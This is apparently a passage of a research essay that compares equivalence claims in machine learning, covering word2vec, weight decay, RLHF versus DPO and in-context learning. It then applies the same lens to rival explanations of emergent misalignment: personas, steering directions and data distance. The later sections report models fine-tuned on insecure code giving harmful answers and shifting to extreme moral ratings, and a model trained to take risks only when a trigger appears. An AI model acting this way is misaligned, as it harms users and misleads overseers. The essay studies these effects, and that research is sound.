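Programs that process language often represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. The older way to get such vectors is to count. One draws up a table with a row for every word and a column for every word that might appear near it, and fills each cell with a measure of how strongly the two go together. A common measure is *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

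PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [*P*(*w*, *c*) / (*P*(*w*) × *P*(*c*))].

Each row then serves as the vector for one word, often after some compression.

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced *skip-gram with negative sampling*, a method that looked quite different and became popular through the program word2vec. It learns the vectors by distinguishing real pairs of neighbouring words from fake ones. For each real pair, the program makes *k* fake pairs by keeping the word and drawing a new neighbour at random, in proportion to how common each neighbour is. The estimated probability that a pair is real is σ(**w**·**c**), where **w** is the word's vector, **c** is the neighbour's, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the vectors to make these estimates as accurate as possible.

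Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this training leads. Suppose a pair occurs *n* times in the text and the program makes *m* fake copies of it on average. With *x* for **w**·**c**, the pair contributes *n* log σ(*x*) + *m* log σ(−*x*) to the quantity that training maximises. Setting the derivative to zero gives *n*σ(−*x*) = *m*σ(*x*). Since σ(*x*)/σ(−*x*) equals e^*x*, the best value is *x* = log(*n*/*m*). But *m* is just *k* times the number of times the pair would occur by chance, so

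**w**·**c** = PMI(*w*, *c*) − log *k*.

In other words, the ideal word2vec vectors multiply out to the old table, with the same constant subtracted from every cell.

Suppose two words have probabilities 0.01 and 0.02. They would occur together by chance with probability 0.0002. If they actually occur together with probability 0.001, their PMI is ln 5, or about 1.61, and when *k* is 5 the entry is ln 5 − ln 5 = 0. Counting pairs gives the same answer. In a million real pairs, the two words occur together 1,000 times. The first word appears in 10,000 real pairs, which lead to 50,000 fake ones. The second word appears in 2% of those fake pairs, which is also 1,000. Half of all copies of the pair are therefore real, which matches σ(0) = 1/2.

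The derivation assumes that each product **w**·**c** can take its best value without disturbing the others. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) points out that the proof therefore needs vectors with at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has words, though later work has relaxed this requirement. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, but their longest trained vectors had only 1,000 numbers. Vectors that short can't reproduce every cell of the table exactly, so the result depends on how a method weights errors in different cells. Word2vec's training gives more weight to frequent pairs, while singular value decomposition, the usual way to compress the table, weights all cells equally.

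The methods did about equally well at ranking pairs of words by similarity, but they differed on grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to what?". At the best settings for each, accuracy on these was 62.7% for word2vec's vectors and 44.8% for the compressed table. An uncompressed table with its negative entries set to zero reached only 46.6%, even though it came within 0.0001% of the best possible score on word2vec's training objective. So two sets of vectors can be almost equally good by the measure that is supposed to make them equivalent and still perform differently in use. Levy and Goldberg suspected that word2vec did better because it gives extra weight to frequent pairs, and grammatical analogies depend on common words such as "the" and "many".

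A systematic comparison by Marco Baroni and colleagues had found that prediction beat counting on many tasks, which was odd if the two were so nearly the same. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, traced much of the gap to small design choices in word2vec that had little to do with prediction. For example, the program randomly drops very common words, gives close neighbours more weight than distant ones, and draws rare words as fake neighbours more often than their frequency warrants. Most of these choices work with counting too, but Baroni and colleagues had compared a tuned version of word2vec with untuned counting. Levy and colleagues built 672 sets of vectors with different combinations of these choices and ran them on eight tests. Good settings raised scores over the plain versions by more than 6 percentage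 points on average and by up to 15.7, and no method was consistently best.

Even after tuning, word2vec scored 64.5% on grammatical analogies, against 53.5% for the table. Levy and colleagues suggested that the weighting of frequent pairs and the negative entries that the table leaves out might explain this gap. Both depart from the conditions under which the methods are equivalent. The design choices played the role of the auxiliary assumptions in Duhem's argument, because they produced most of the difference in results but people credited it to the theory.

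### Two ways to keep weights small

A neural network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. Large weights can be a sign that the network has fitted chance patterns in its training data, so developers often push weights towards zero. One way is *L2 regularisation*, which adds a penalty to the *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Another is *weight decay*, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each training step, without changing the loss.

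In plain gradient descent the two are the same. Each step moves the weights θ against the gradient ∇*f*, the direction in which the loss *f* rises fastest, by an amount that depends on the learning rate α. A penalty of (λ′/2)‖θ‖² adds λ′θ to the gradient, so the new weights are

θ − α∇*f* − αλ′θ = (1 − αλ′)θ − α∇*f*.

This is weight decay with a factor of 1 − λ when λ = αλ′. The equivalence is so familiar that popular software libraries implemented the L2 penalty and called it "weight decay".

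The match depends on all weights having the same learning rate, which they don't under Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so that weights with large gradients don't change too much at once. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam also divides the penalty's contribution to the step.

Consider two weights that both equal 1. One has had gradients of around 10, and the other of around 0.1. Let the learning rate be 0.001 and λ′ be 0.01, so that the matching decay λ is 0.00001. Leaving aside the part of the step that comes from the original loss, one step shrinks each weight by roughly these amounts:

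| Training method | Weight with gradients around 10 | Weight with gradients around 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, L2 or decay | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Adam with an L2 penalty | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Adam with weight decay | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

Under Adam with an L2 penalty, the second weight shrinks a hundred times as fast as the first, although the two are equally large. No single λ′ can fix this, because to shrink by 0.00001 the first weight needs a λ′ of 0.1 and the second a λ′ of 0.001. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proves that, in general, no single L2 coefficient can reproduce weight decay unless the algorithm scales all gradients equally. The paper also shows that the match can be restored by giving each weight its own penalty in proportion to its scaling, which in the example gives exactly 0.1 and 0.001. This requires each weight's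 scaling to stay fixed, whereas Adam's changes at every step.

The difference mattered in practice. Image classifiers trained with Adam often did worse on new images than those trained with ordinary gradient descent, and researchers had proposed several explanations, some of them about the nature of adaptive methods. In Loshchilov and Hutter's tests on small images, Adam with an L2 penalty did no better than Adam without one. Their version with true weight decay, AdamW, reduced test error by 15% relative to Adam and came close to ordinary gradient descent. AdamW has since become a standard tool for language models, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical decay setting for training them. The old equation was correct, but people had kept relying on it after switching to Adam, which it didn't cover.

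### Learning from preferences with and without a reward model

Developers often improve a chatbot by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores answers. The chatbot then writes new answers, and further training makes high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the chatbot before this stage. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model or new answers.

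Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived their method from the RLHF objective. For a given prompt, let π(*y*) be the probability that the chatbot gives answer *y*, π_ref(*y*) the reference model's probability, and *r*(*y*) the reward. RLHF maximises

Σ π(*y*) [*r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*))],

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define

π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

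with *Z* chosen to make the probabilities add up to one. Some rearranging turns the objective into β log *Z* − β KL(π‖π\*). The last term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. Since *Z* does not depend on π, the best the chatbot can do is match π\* exactly.

Solving the same equation for the reward gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) + β log *Z*. RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)). *Z* is the same for both answers, so it cancels. This leaves a formula for human preferences that contains only the chatbot's and the reference model's probabilities, and DPO fits that formula to the comparisons.

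Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time, the reference model gives A 20% of the time and B 80%, and β is 1. A reward model fitted to these preferences would score A higher by ln 4, because σ(ln 4) = 0.8. RLHF then multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by four, so the chatbot gives each answer half the time. DPO directly fits probabilities that satisfy ln(π(A)/0.2) − ln(π(B)/0.8) = ln 4. The solution is also half and half, since ln 2.5 + ln 1.6 = ln 4.

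Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best chatbot, so Rafailov and colleagues treat rewards that differ only in this way as equivalent. They also tested DPO against PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. DPO did at least as well, and it beat PPO's best result on summaries of Reddit posts.

Later comparisons mostly went the other way. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why. They first proved that the two approaches have the same optima if the reward model and the chatbot can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the true optimum. When there is a reference model, the proof also assumes that the best chatbot is among those that training could produce. The theorem holds for any number of comparisons. They then tried to reproduce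 these ideal conditions in an experiment on summarising Reddit posts. Both methods started from the same model and used the same human comparisons and the same DPO training algorithm. In the *online* version, the chatbot wrote 25 new summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became a new comparison. The *offline* version, ordinary DPO, used only the original comparisons.

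The online version still won, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in how often GPT-4o preferred its summaries. This is puzzling, because the reward model had learned from the same comparisons. Passing data through a reward model can lose information but cannot add any. Swamy and colleagues examined five explanations and found each at best incomplete:

| Proposed reason for the gap | Evidence against it as the whole story |
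|---|---|
| New summaries are informative in themselves | Their rankings come from a reward model that learned from the old comparisons |
| Offline training does not keep the chatbot close enough to the reference model | Both versions used the same penalty |
| Extra samples make the best chatbot easier to find | Nearly tripling the data with new prompts barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved on DPO when all the data came from one model |
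| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They did, but they were also better on familiar ones, which is just as puzzling |

The favoured explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network needs fewer examples to learn a simple reward function than a complicated one, even if it can represent both. Online training then only has to search among chatbots that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline training searches among all chatbots. On summaries, a reward model much smaller than the chatbot picked out good answers about as well as one the same size as the chatbot, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them.

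This explanation predicts that the gap should close when judging is as hard as writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested that in two ways. When the summaries had only two words, the advantage of online training fell to about 1 percentage point. In the other test, the reward was the overlap between a summary and one that a person had written. To compute that reward, a model would need the human summary, which it could then simply output. Online training gave no advantage in this test. These results are much better evidence for the explanation than another demonstration of the gap would be, since none of the other five explanations obviously predicts that the gap would close in these cases. Still, the experiments covered one kind of task on fairly small models, and the online method was a form of DPO with new data, not PPO. The researchers say only that they found less evidence against this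 hypothesis than against the others.

Translating between rewards and chatbots is also much harder in one direction. Taking the logarithm of a chatbot's probabilities gives a reward, but finding the best chatbot for a reward requires solving a reinforcement-learning problem. Philosophical tests of equivalence depend on whether a translation exists, and mostly not on how hard it is to carry out. But when a network has to learn from limited data, that difficulty can determine the result.

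Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compared the two methods when the other conditions fail. If the chatbot cannot represent the ideal behaviour but the reward model can represent the true reward, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better. If only the reward model falls short, the order reverses. If both models fall short, the methods perform equally when the models can represent matching sets of functions, and otherwise either may do better. Performance can also differ when data is limited, even if both models are good enough. In one example the true reward depends on only *k* of *d* features. With *n* comparisons, DPO's error is at least on the order of *d*/*n*, while RLHF can reach an error of roughly (*k* log *d*)/*n*. With 1,000 features of which 5 matter, that is about 1,000/*n* against 35/*n*, ignoring constants.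 Neither method is therefore better in general, although the two have the same ideal solution.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Given "sea → mer, dog → chien, cat →", a model will probably continue with "chat", the French for "cat". Researchers call this *in-context learning* and have explained it in two vocabularies.

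On one account, the model carries out gradient descent as it reads. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed how a transformer, the type of network behind language models, could do this while its weights stay fixed. Suppose the task is to predict a number *y* from a number *x* with a rule *y* = *Wx*, starting from *W* = 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error over *N* examples sets *W* to (η/*N*) Σ *yᵢxᵢ*, where η is the learning rate. The prediction for a new input *x* is then (η/*N*) Σ *yᵢ*(*xᵢx*), a sum of the example answers, each weighted by the product of its input with the new one. A transformer's attention layers compute sums of this kind if we leave out softmax, a step that rescales the weights in the sum. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, a new input of 3 and a learning rate of 0.4, gradient descent sets *W* to 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2 and predicts 6. The attention layer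 computes 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 6, without storing a value for *W*.

On the other account, which Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed, the model is doing Bayesian inference. Pre-training has taught it many possible tasks, and the examples tell it which one it is facing:

*P*(answer | prompt) = Σ *P*(answer | task, prompt) × *P*(task | prompt),

where the sum runs over the tasks. After the example 2 → 4, the task might be doubling or squaring. After 3 → 6, squaring is out, and nearly all the probability goes to doubling.

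For some tasks, gradient descent and Bayesian inference can both be correct accounts of what a model does. If the examples lie along a line with some random noise, and the slopes of such lines follow a bell curve around zero, the best Bayesian prediction comes from the line that minimises squared error plus an L2 penalty of the right size. Gradient descent on that sum reaches the same line if run for long enough. In this setting, "gradient descent" describes a procedure for reaching the answer that "Bayesian inference" describes.

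Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, asked whether any of this applies to real language models. They separated two claims that people had treated as one. The weaker claim, which von Oswald's construction supports, is that for a given task, *some* transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The stronger claim, made by Damai Dai and colleagues, is that the equivalence holds for the weights that ordinary pre-training produces. Much of the evidence came from transformers trained only on sequences of examples from the same kind of task they were tested on. The hand-built weights were also unlike real ones. For Meta's language model LLaMA-7B, the construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer zeros.

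Shen and colleagues' most direct argument against equating in-context learning with gradient descent is based on the order of the examples. Full-batch gradient descent averages over the examples, so shuffling them changes nothing. If in-context learning were the same algorithm, shuffling the examples in a prompt would change nothing either. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of sorting news stories by topic, in ten different orders, and measured how much its output probabilities varied. They also fine-tuned the model on the same examples. In-context learning depended on the order far more than fine-tuning did, even when the fine-tuning used Adam or took the examples one at a time, which lets order affect the result.

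Other comparisons also found differences between the two methods. The ten most likely next words after fine-tuning overlapped less with those from in-context learning than those from two differently ordered prompts did with each other. Fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight news examples and needed 512 to reach 69%, while in-context learning did well with a handful. These results rule out the strong claim for batch gradient descent, but not for every variant, because it was not feasible to search every part of the network where an order-dependent version might be running.

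The order test counts against batch gradient descent, but it counts equally against an ideal Bayesian learner that treats the examples as interchangeable. If the examples are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies together the probability of each, and the order of the factors doesn't change the product. Such a learner would therefore ignore order too. A Bayesian can reply that order carries information in ordinary text, so a model that learned from such text should not treat examples as interchangeable. That may well be true, but it is an extra assumption that would need its own test.

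Researchers have since continued to use both vocabularies. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied transformers trained on mixtures of tasks. In three settings, the models' behaviour matched a blend of two Bayesian predictors, one that assumes the new task was seen in training and one that allows for any task in the wider family. On their account, pre-training shifts the balance between the two. This gives a single explanation for effects that had looked separate, such as the change in strategy when the training tasks become varied enough.

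*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides a model's error into the uncertainty that even an ideal Bayesian predictor would have and a "Bayes gap" between the model and that ideal. Any predictor's squared error can be divided this way, so what we learn about a particular model depends on how small its gap is. The title of *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) limits the Bayesian claim to averages. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends a Bayesian account to large language models and treats prompting and steering as two ways of changing the same beliefs.

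Work on gradient descent has moved further from the original simple version. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with softmax may learn to classify by "kernel gradient descent", which can handle more than straight lines. *Context Collapse* (2026) presents both accounts as current theories. It also describes Kwangjun Ahn and colleagues' result that the best possible attention layer for a regression task performs one step of *preconditioned* gradient descent. Preconditioning scales some directions more than others, much as Adam does with individual weights. The gradient-descent account has good support in small models with simple tasks. For large language models, nobody has yet shown that the two accounts coincide, or that either is exactly right.

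### Looking where a condition fails

Each of these equivalences holds under its conditions, and the methods differed where a condition failed: when vectors were shorter than the vocabulary, when weights had different learning rates, or when one model could represent something the other could not. The conditions in an equivalence proof therefore show what one would have to change to tell the methods apart. Experiments that meet all the conditions can't reveal a difference, however many there are. For example, someone who compared L2 regularisation with weight decay only under plain gradient descent would find perfect agreement every time.

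Explanations of emergent misalignment don't come with such proofs, but two of them can be the same only if certain conditions hold. If "the model has taken on a malicious persona" just means "its activations have moved along a certain direction", then that direction should represent the same character whatever the prompt, and removing it should remove everything the character does. If describing a persona is just another way to describe closeness to the training data, then two datasets that are equally close to a question should affect the answer in the same way, even if they suggest different characters. Any of these conditions could fail, and a case where one does would be a good place to look for different predictions.

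Two of the cases also show why results should be compared with care. Levy and colleagues found that an apparent difference between methods may come from settings that nobody thought to match, and studies of emergent misalignment differ in their models, training data and test questions. A demonstration that a network *could* represent a persona as a single direction would, like von Oswald's construction, show only that the translation is possible. Researchers would still have to examine trained models to find out whether any of them works that way.

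## Can talk of personas be translated into talk of directions or data?

The persona explanation is easier to compare with the others once it has a formula. If a model plays characters, the probability that it gives the answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *c*, *x*) × *P*(*c* | *x*),

where the sum runs over the characters *c*. This is the Bayesian formula for in-context learning with characters in place of tasks, and statisticians call it a *mixture*. Each character has a share, *P*(*c* | *x*), which is the probability that it is the one answering this prompt. Suppose an honest assistant never recommends antifreeze, a malicious one recommends it 60% of the time, and the malicious one has a share of one third. The model then recommends antifreeze 20% of the time.

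The idea is older than the work on emergent misalignment. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Joshi and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a mixture of personas, inferred from pre-training text, governs how truthful a model is. They also showed that fine-tuning a model on some facts may make it more truthful about unrelated ones.

### Fine-tuning as evidence about the character

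Fine-tuning could change the shares in this formula, the characters themselves, or both. Marks and colleagues describe a view they call "fine-tuning = conditioning", on which it changes only the shares, roughly as Bayes' rule would. Take a malicious character *M* and an honest one *H*. Each training example, a prompt *xᵢ* with its answer *yᵢ*, adds one term to the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

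log-odds of *M* after training = log-odds of *M* before + Σ log [*P*(*yᵢ* | *M*, *xᵢ*) / *P*(*yᵢ* | *H*, *xᵢ*)].

If this were exactly right, we could translate talk of data into talk of personas. A dataset would affect the model only through how much more likely one character is than the other to give each answer in it.

Marks and colleagues think the view is too strong. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user's message in which a coin toss decides between two tasks, one the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The model had to continue the message from just before the result. In a version where heads meant the preferred task, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The underlying pre-trained model usually gave the two results about equal chances. If training had changed only the model's opinion of the Assistant, the two results should have stayed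 about equally likely in a user's message. The Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, but such an effect would be more than an update on who the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues also cite studies that found some features only after post-training, though in one study these were less than 1% of all features.

The size of the training set raises another problem. Even if each of the 6,000 insecure-code examples was only 1% more likely to come from a malicious character than from an honest one, the ratios would multiply to nearly 10²⁶, making the malicious character almost certain even from starting odds of 1 to 99. Yet most of GPT-4o's answers were not clearly misaligned, even on the selected questions. Perhaps the malicious character usually hides its malice, or perhaps training gives each example far less weight than Bayes' rule would, but both are extra assumptions. Training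 twice on the same examples also changes a network further, although a Bayesian would learn nothing new from the repeats.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether models can still play different characters after fine-tuning. They had GPT-4o and three other models fill in a moral questionnaire in the roles of 100 personas, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora, and repeated each question ten times. If fine-tuning changes only which character plays the Assistant, a model told which role to play should answer much as before. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%, and all four models gave less consistent answers when asked the same question again in the same role.

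Secure code had a similar though weaker effect. It raised GPT-4o's extreme ratings to 48% and caused most of the loss of consistency, so much of the change is not due to harmful data. A defender of fixed characters could also say that a malicious character is now playing the tour guide badly. Costa and Vicente argue that the characters deteriorate, without denying that the shares change as well. If they are right, the conditioning formula leaves something out.

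### Personas as positions along a direction

Eric Bigelow, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues translate between personas and directions in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They set one target persona *c* against everything else and assume that its log-odds equal *w*·*h* plus a constant, where *h* is the activation and *w* is a fixed vector. Steering along a vector *v* with strength *m* then adds *m*(*w*·*v*) to the log-odds, whatever *h* was. On this assumption, moving an activation along *w* is the same thing as raising the persona's probability.

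Examples in the prompt also raise the log-odds, because they are evidence for the persona. The full formula is

log-odds of *c* = *b* + *am* + γ*N*^(1−α).

Here *b* is the starting log-odds, *a* is the effect of one unit of steering, and *N* is the number of examples in the prompt that fit the persona. The other two parameters set how the evidence builds up. If α is 0, every example counts equally, as independent evidence should, and if α is larger, each example adds less than the one before.

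Suppose a persona starts at odds of 1 to 99, a log-odds of −4.60, and twelve independent examples each favour it by 1.5 to 1. Together they add 12 × ln 1.5, or 4.87, which raises the log-odds to 0.27, a probability of about 0.57. A steering vector that adds 4.87 gives the same probability with no examples. Six examples and a vector that adds 2.43 also give it. Real models learn from examples more slowly than this. With α at 0.5 and the same γ, twelve examples would raise the probability only to about 0.04, and reaching 0.57 would take 144.

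Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?". The personas were psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, or convinced that life has no meaning. They varied the steering strength and put up to 128 examples in the prompt. For each model and persona, they fitted the four parameters to 725 average probabilities, leaving out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicting the probabilities at those strengths. For Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The results for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B were almost the same. The formula also predicted how many examples were needed to make the persona's answer the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97.

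Four parameters are few for 725 averages, so this is a real success, but the correlation somewhat overstates it. Most of the left-out strengths lay between strengths used in the fit, and the probabilities mostly climb smoothly towards 1, so another S-shaped formula might have done nearly as well. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tended to show.

Bigelow and colleagues say that steering changes the model's *prior*, its belief before any evidence, while examples supply the evidence. This is partly a choice of words, since a sum of log-odds is the same whichever term is called the prior. Experiments can test whether steering adds the same amount to the log-odds for every input, and whether the effect of the examples is simply added to that amount.

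### Where prompting and steering come apart

In the worked example, twelve examples and a vector have the same effect on one prompt. If we added a note to the end of the prompt that an actor wrote the twelve answers while rehearsing a villain's part, the answers would be weak evidence about who is speaking, and a good Bayesian's log-odds would fall back towards −4.60. But the formula would still add 4.87 for the vector.

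The match also fails under strong steering. Beyond a certain strength, which differed between personas, the models' answers drifted towards an even split between yes and no, even after many examples. Growing certainty about a persona should not have that effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that belief may be linear only in part of the activation space.

A prompt's effect also varies more from one token (a word or piece of a word) to the next than a steering vector's does. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a kind of steering and tries to imitate it with simpler interventions. Popular steering methods did not faithfully reproduce how prompts work, but the imitation improved when the steering strength could vary by token. For more complex instructions, moving along a single direction was not enough, and prompting still worked better.

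Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, deny that steering and in-context learning are equivalent. They prove that, with probability one, no prompt produces the same activations as steering. There are only finitely many prompts of a given length, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and shifting one of these points by a vector almost never lands on another. But the proof rules out only exact matches. It builds on a result that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation, so by this standard "Hi" and "Hello" would not be equivalent either.

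Their experiments are more informative. In a small Llama model, adding examples to the prompt eventually made the behaviour more like that of a steered model, while the activations moved further from the steered ones. This suggests that prompting and steering produce similar behaviour in different ways. However, the distance they used counts every difference between two activations, including effects of a longer prompt that may not influence the behaviour. The experiments therefore don't show whether the parts of the activations that do influence it match.

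### Fine-tuning as a constant vector

Prompting and steering leave the network itself unchanged, but emergent misalignment arises from fine-tuning, so applying this translation to it also requires describing the effect of fine-tuning in terms of directions. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning sometimes does little more than add a direction. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. In one task, the model learned to choose either the safe or the risky option in made-up scenarios, and could afterwards report whether it was cautious or risk-seeking. In another, it saw inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless codename, and could afterwards say what the function was.

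Wang and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter at a single layer and measured what it contributed to the activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the contributions lay along one line. A single vector extracted from them reproduced part of the effect, and a vector trained from scratch did as well as LoRA or better. The words most closely associated with the "safe" vector included "cautious" and "lowering". In this case, "training made the model cautious" and "training added a vector" look like two descriptions of one change.

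The match was less close in other experiments. For the function task, Wang and colleagues added the trained vector only at the codename, and new training runs gave vectors that pointed in quite different directions but had the same effect. They also trained a model to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. A vector added to every prompt could produce this conditional behaviour on prompts like those in training, because later layers responded to it differently when the trigger was present. So a constant change in the activations need not produce a constant change in the log-odds, contrary to the assumption behind the formula in *Belief Dynamics*.

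Adding a constant vector to a layer's output reproduces only part of the change that fine-tuning can make. A layer that computes *Wh* + *b*, where *W* is a table of weights and *b* is now a fixed vector, computes (*W* + Δ*W*)*h* + (*b* + Δ*b*) after fine-tuning, so its output changes by Δ*Wh* + Δ*b*. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works* that steering supplies only Δ*b*, which is the same for every input, whereas Δ*Wh* depends on *h*.

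They also scaled the changes from fine-tuning up and down, as one does with a steering vector, on tasks that included the psychopathy questions. Fine-tuning, LoRA and steering gave similar curves, in which the log-odds rose roughly in a straight line at small strengths and then levelled off. Their formula fitted these curves closely, but it has nine adjustable numbers, so a close fit is less surprising than it was with four.

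*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that small weight changes and small activation changes have nearly the same effect under certain conditions, and describes a toy case where they differ. A layer outputs *x* + *F*(*x*), where *F*(*x*) equals *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise, so inputs of −1 and 1 give outputs of −1 and 2. If the task calls for −1 and 5, fine-tuning can produce them by multiplying *F* by 4 and leaving the *x* term unchanged. Steering acts on the finished output, and neither adding the same constant to both outputs nor multiplying both by the same number turns −1 and 2 into −1 and 5.

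### What stops each vocabulary from fitting everything

Such differences disappear if steering may use a different vector for every prompt. Adila and colleagues use a theoretical device they call the oracle, which subtracts the starting model's activation from the fine-tuned model's. Adding the resulting vector back to the starting model reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly, so any fine-tuning can be described this way. But we can't use this description to predict anything about a new prompt until someone has run the fine-tuned model on it.

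Even a single steering vector may be one of many that would have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that moving along some directions in activation space, at least by small amounts, doesn't affect the output, so one can add those directions to a steering vector without changing what it does. In tests on two models, adding random perpendicular directions made little difference to traits such as politeness and formality. Vectors from two different extraction methods also had similar effects, even when they pointed in partly opposite directions. This last result is hard to interpret, because two vectors will also have similar effects if neither does much. Still, the paper is right to conclude that successful steering doesn't show that a direction is the only one for a trait.

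Persona explanations are just as flexible, because any set of answers fits a mixture of personas that contains only one character, who would give exactly those answers. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes emergent misalignment to a shift in a "latent control variable" that governs behaviour across tasks. This accounts for broad and persistent misbehaviour, but a hidden variable could link almost any set of behaviours unless we specify in advance which ones it links. Explanations that appeal to data are flexible too, because everything a trained network does is some generalisation from its training, including good behaviour after harmful fine-tuning.

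An explanation has content only if it rules out some results. Suppose a model answers as one of two characters. The malicious one gives harmful answers to 60% of questions about marriage and 30% of questions about politics, and the honest one never does. If the malicious character gives the same share of the answers in both subjects, harmful answers must be twice as common on marriage. Rates of 20% and 10% fit a share of one third. Rates of 20% and 40% fit no share, unless one adds a third character that gives harmful answers more often about politics. Supporters of the persona explanation must therefore fix the list of characters before they see the results.

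The characters in Marks and colleagues' account come from human writing, where some traits tend to go together. For example, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38. Someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century, so a reader of old books could have predicted the link without seeing the model.

Marks and colleagues are more lenient with behaviour that resembles no human character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered no, then apologised and said yes. They suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent Assistant and failing, much as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water will give a character the wrong figure. This may be right, but if every odd result counts as a failed portrayal, human writing no longer limits what the explanation can account for. A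 separate check would help, such as testing whether the model makes the same mistake when it plays other characters.

To test the feature-direction explanation, researchers have to choose the direction before looking at the fine-tuned model, because a direction fitted afterwards to the average change matches it by construction. The activations that Costa and Vicente recorded in one model have 4,096 dimensions. In a space of that size, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Real activations are less evenly spread, so chance matches are closer than that, but it would still be notable if fine-tuning moved the activations along a direction that someone had already picked for another reason.

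The distribution-shift explanation has a similar safeguard. Li and colleagues measure distance in the starting model, so the fine-tuned model could have turned out to misbehave more on distant prompts. Fitting directions case by case, as they also did, weakens this safeguard.

Under constraints like these, the three explanations no longer translate into one another automatically. Let *s*(*x*) be the amount by which fine-tuning raises the log-odds of a misaligned answer to prompt *x*. If *s* can be any function, all three vocabularies can describe it. But with a fixed direction that has a linear effect, *s* is the same for every prompt. With the distances used by Li and colleagues, *s* shrinks as prompts get further from the training data. With a fixed character, *s* depends on what that character would do in each situation.

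Comparing *s* across prompts requires the starting model's rates of misaligned answers as well as the fine-tuned model's. Suppose the starting model's odds of a misaligned answer are 1 to 99 for a plain question and 1 to 9 for the same question in a coding template. Adding 4.87 to both log-odds gives probabilities of about 0.57 and 0.94. A fine-tuned model that gives more misaligned answers in coding contexts may therefore have shifted by the same amount in every context.

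## How does one find an experiment on which the explanations disagree?

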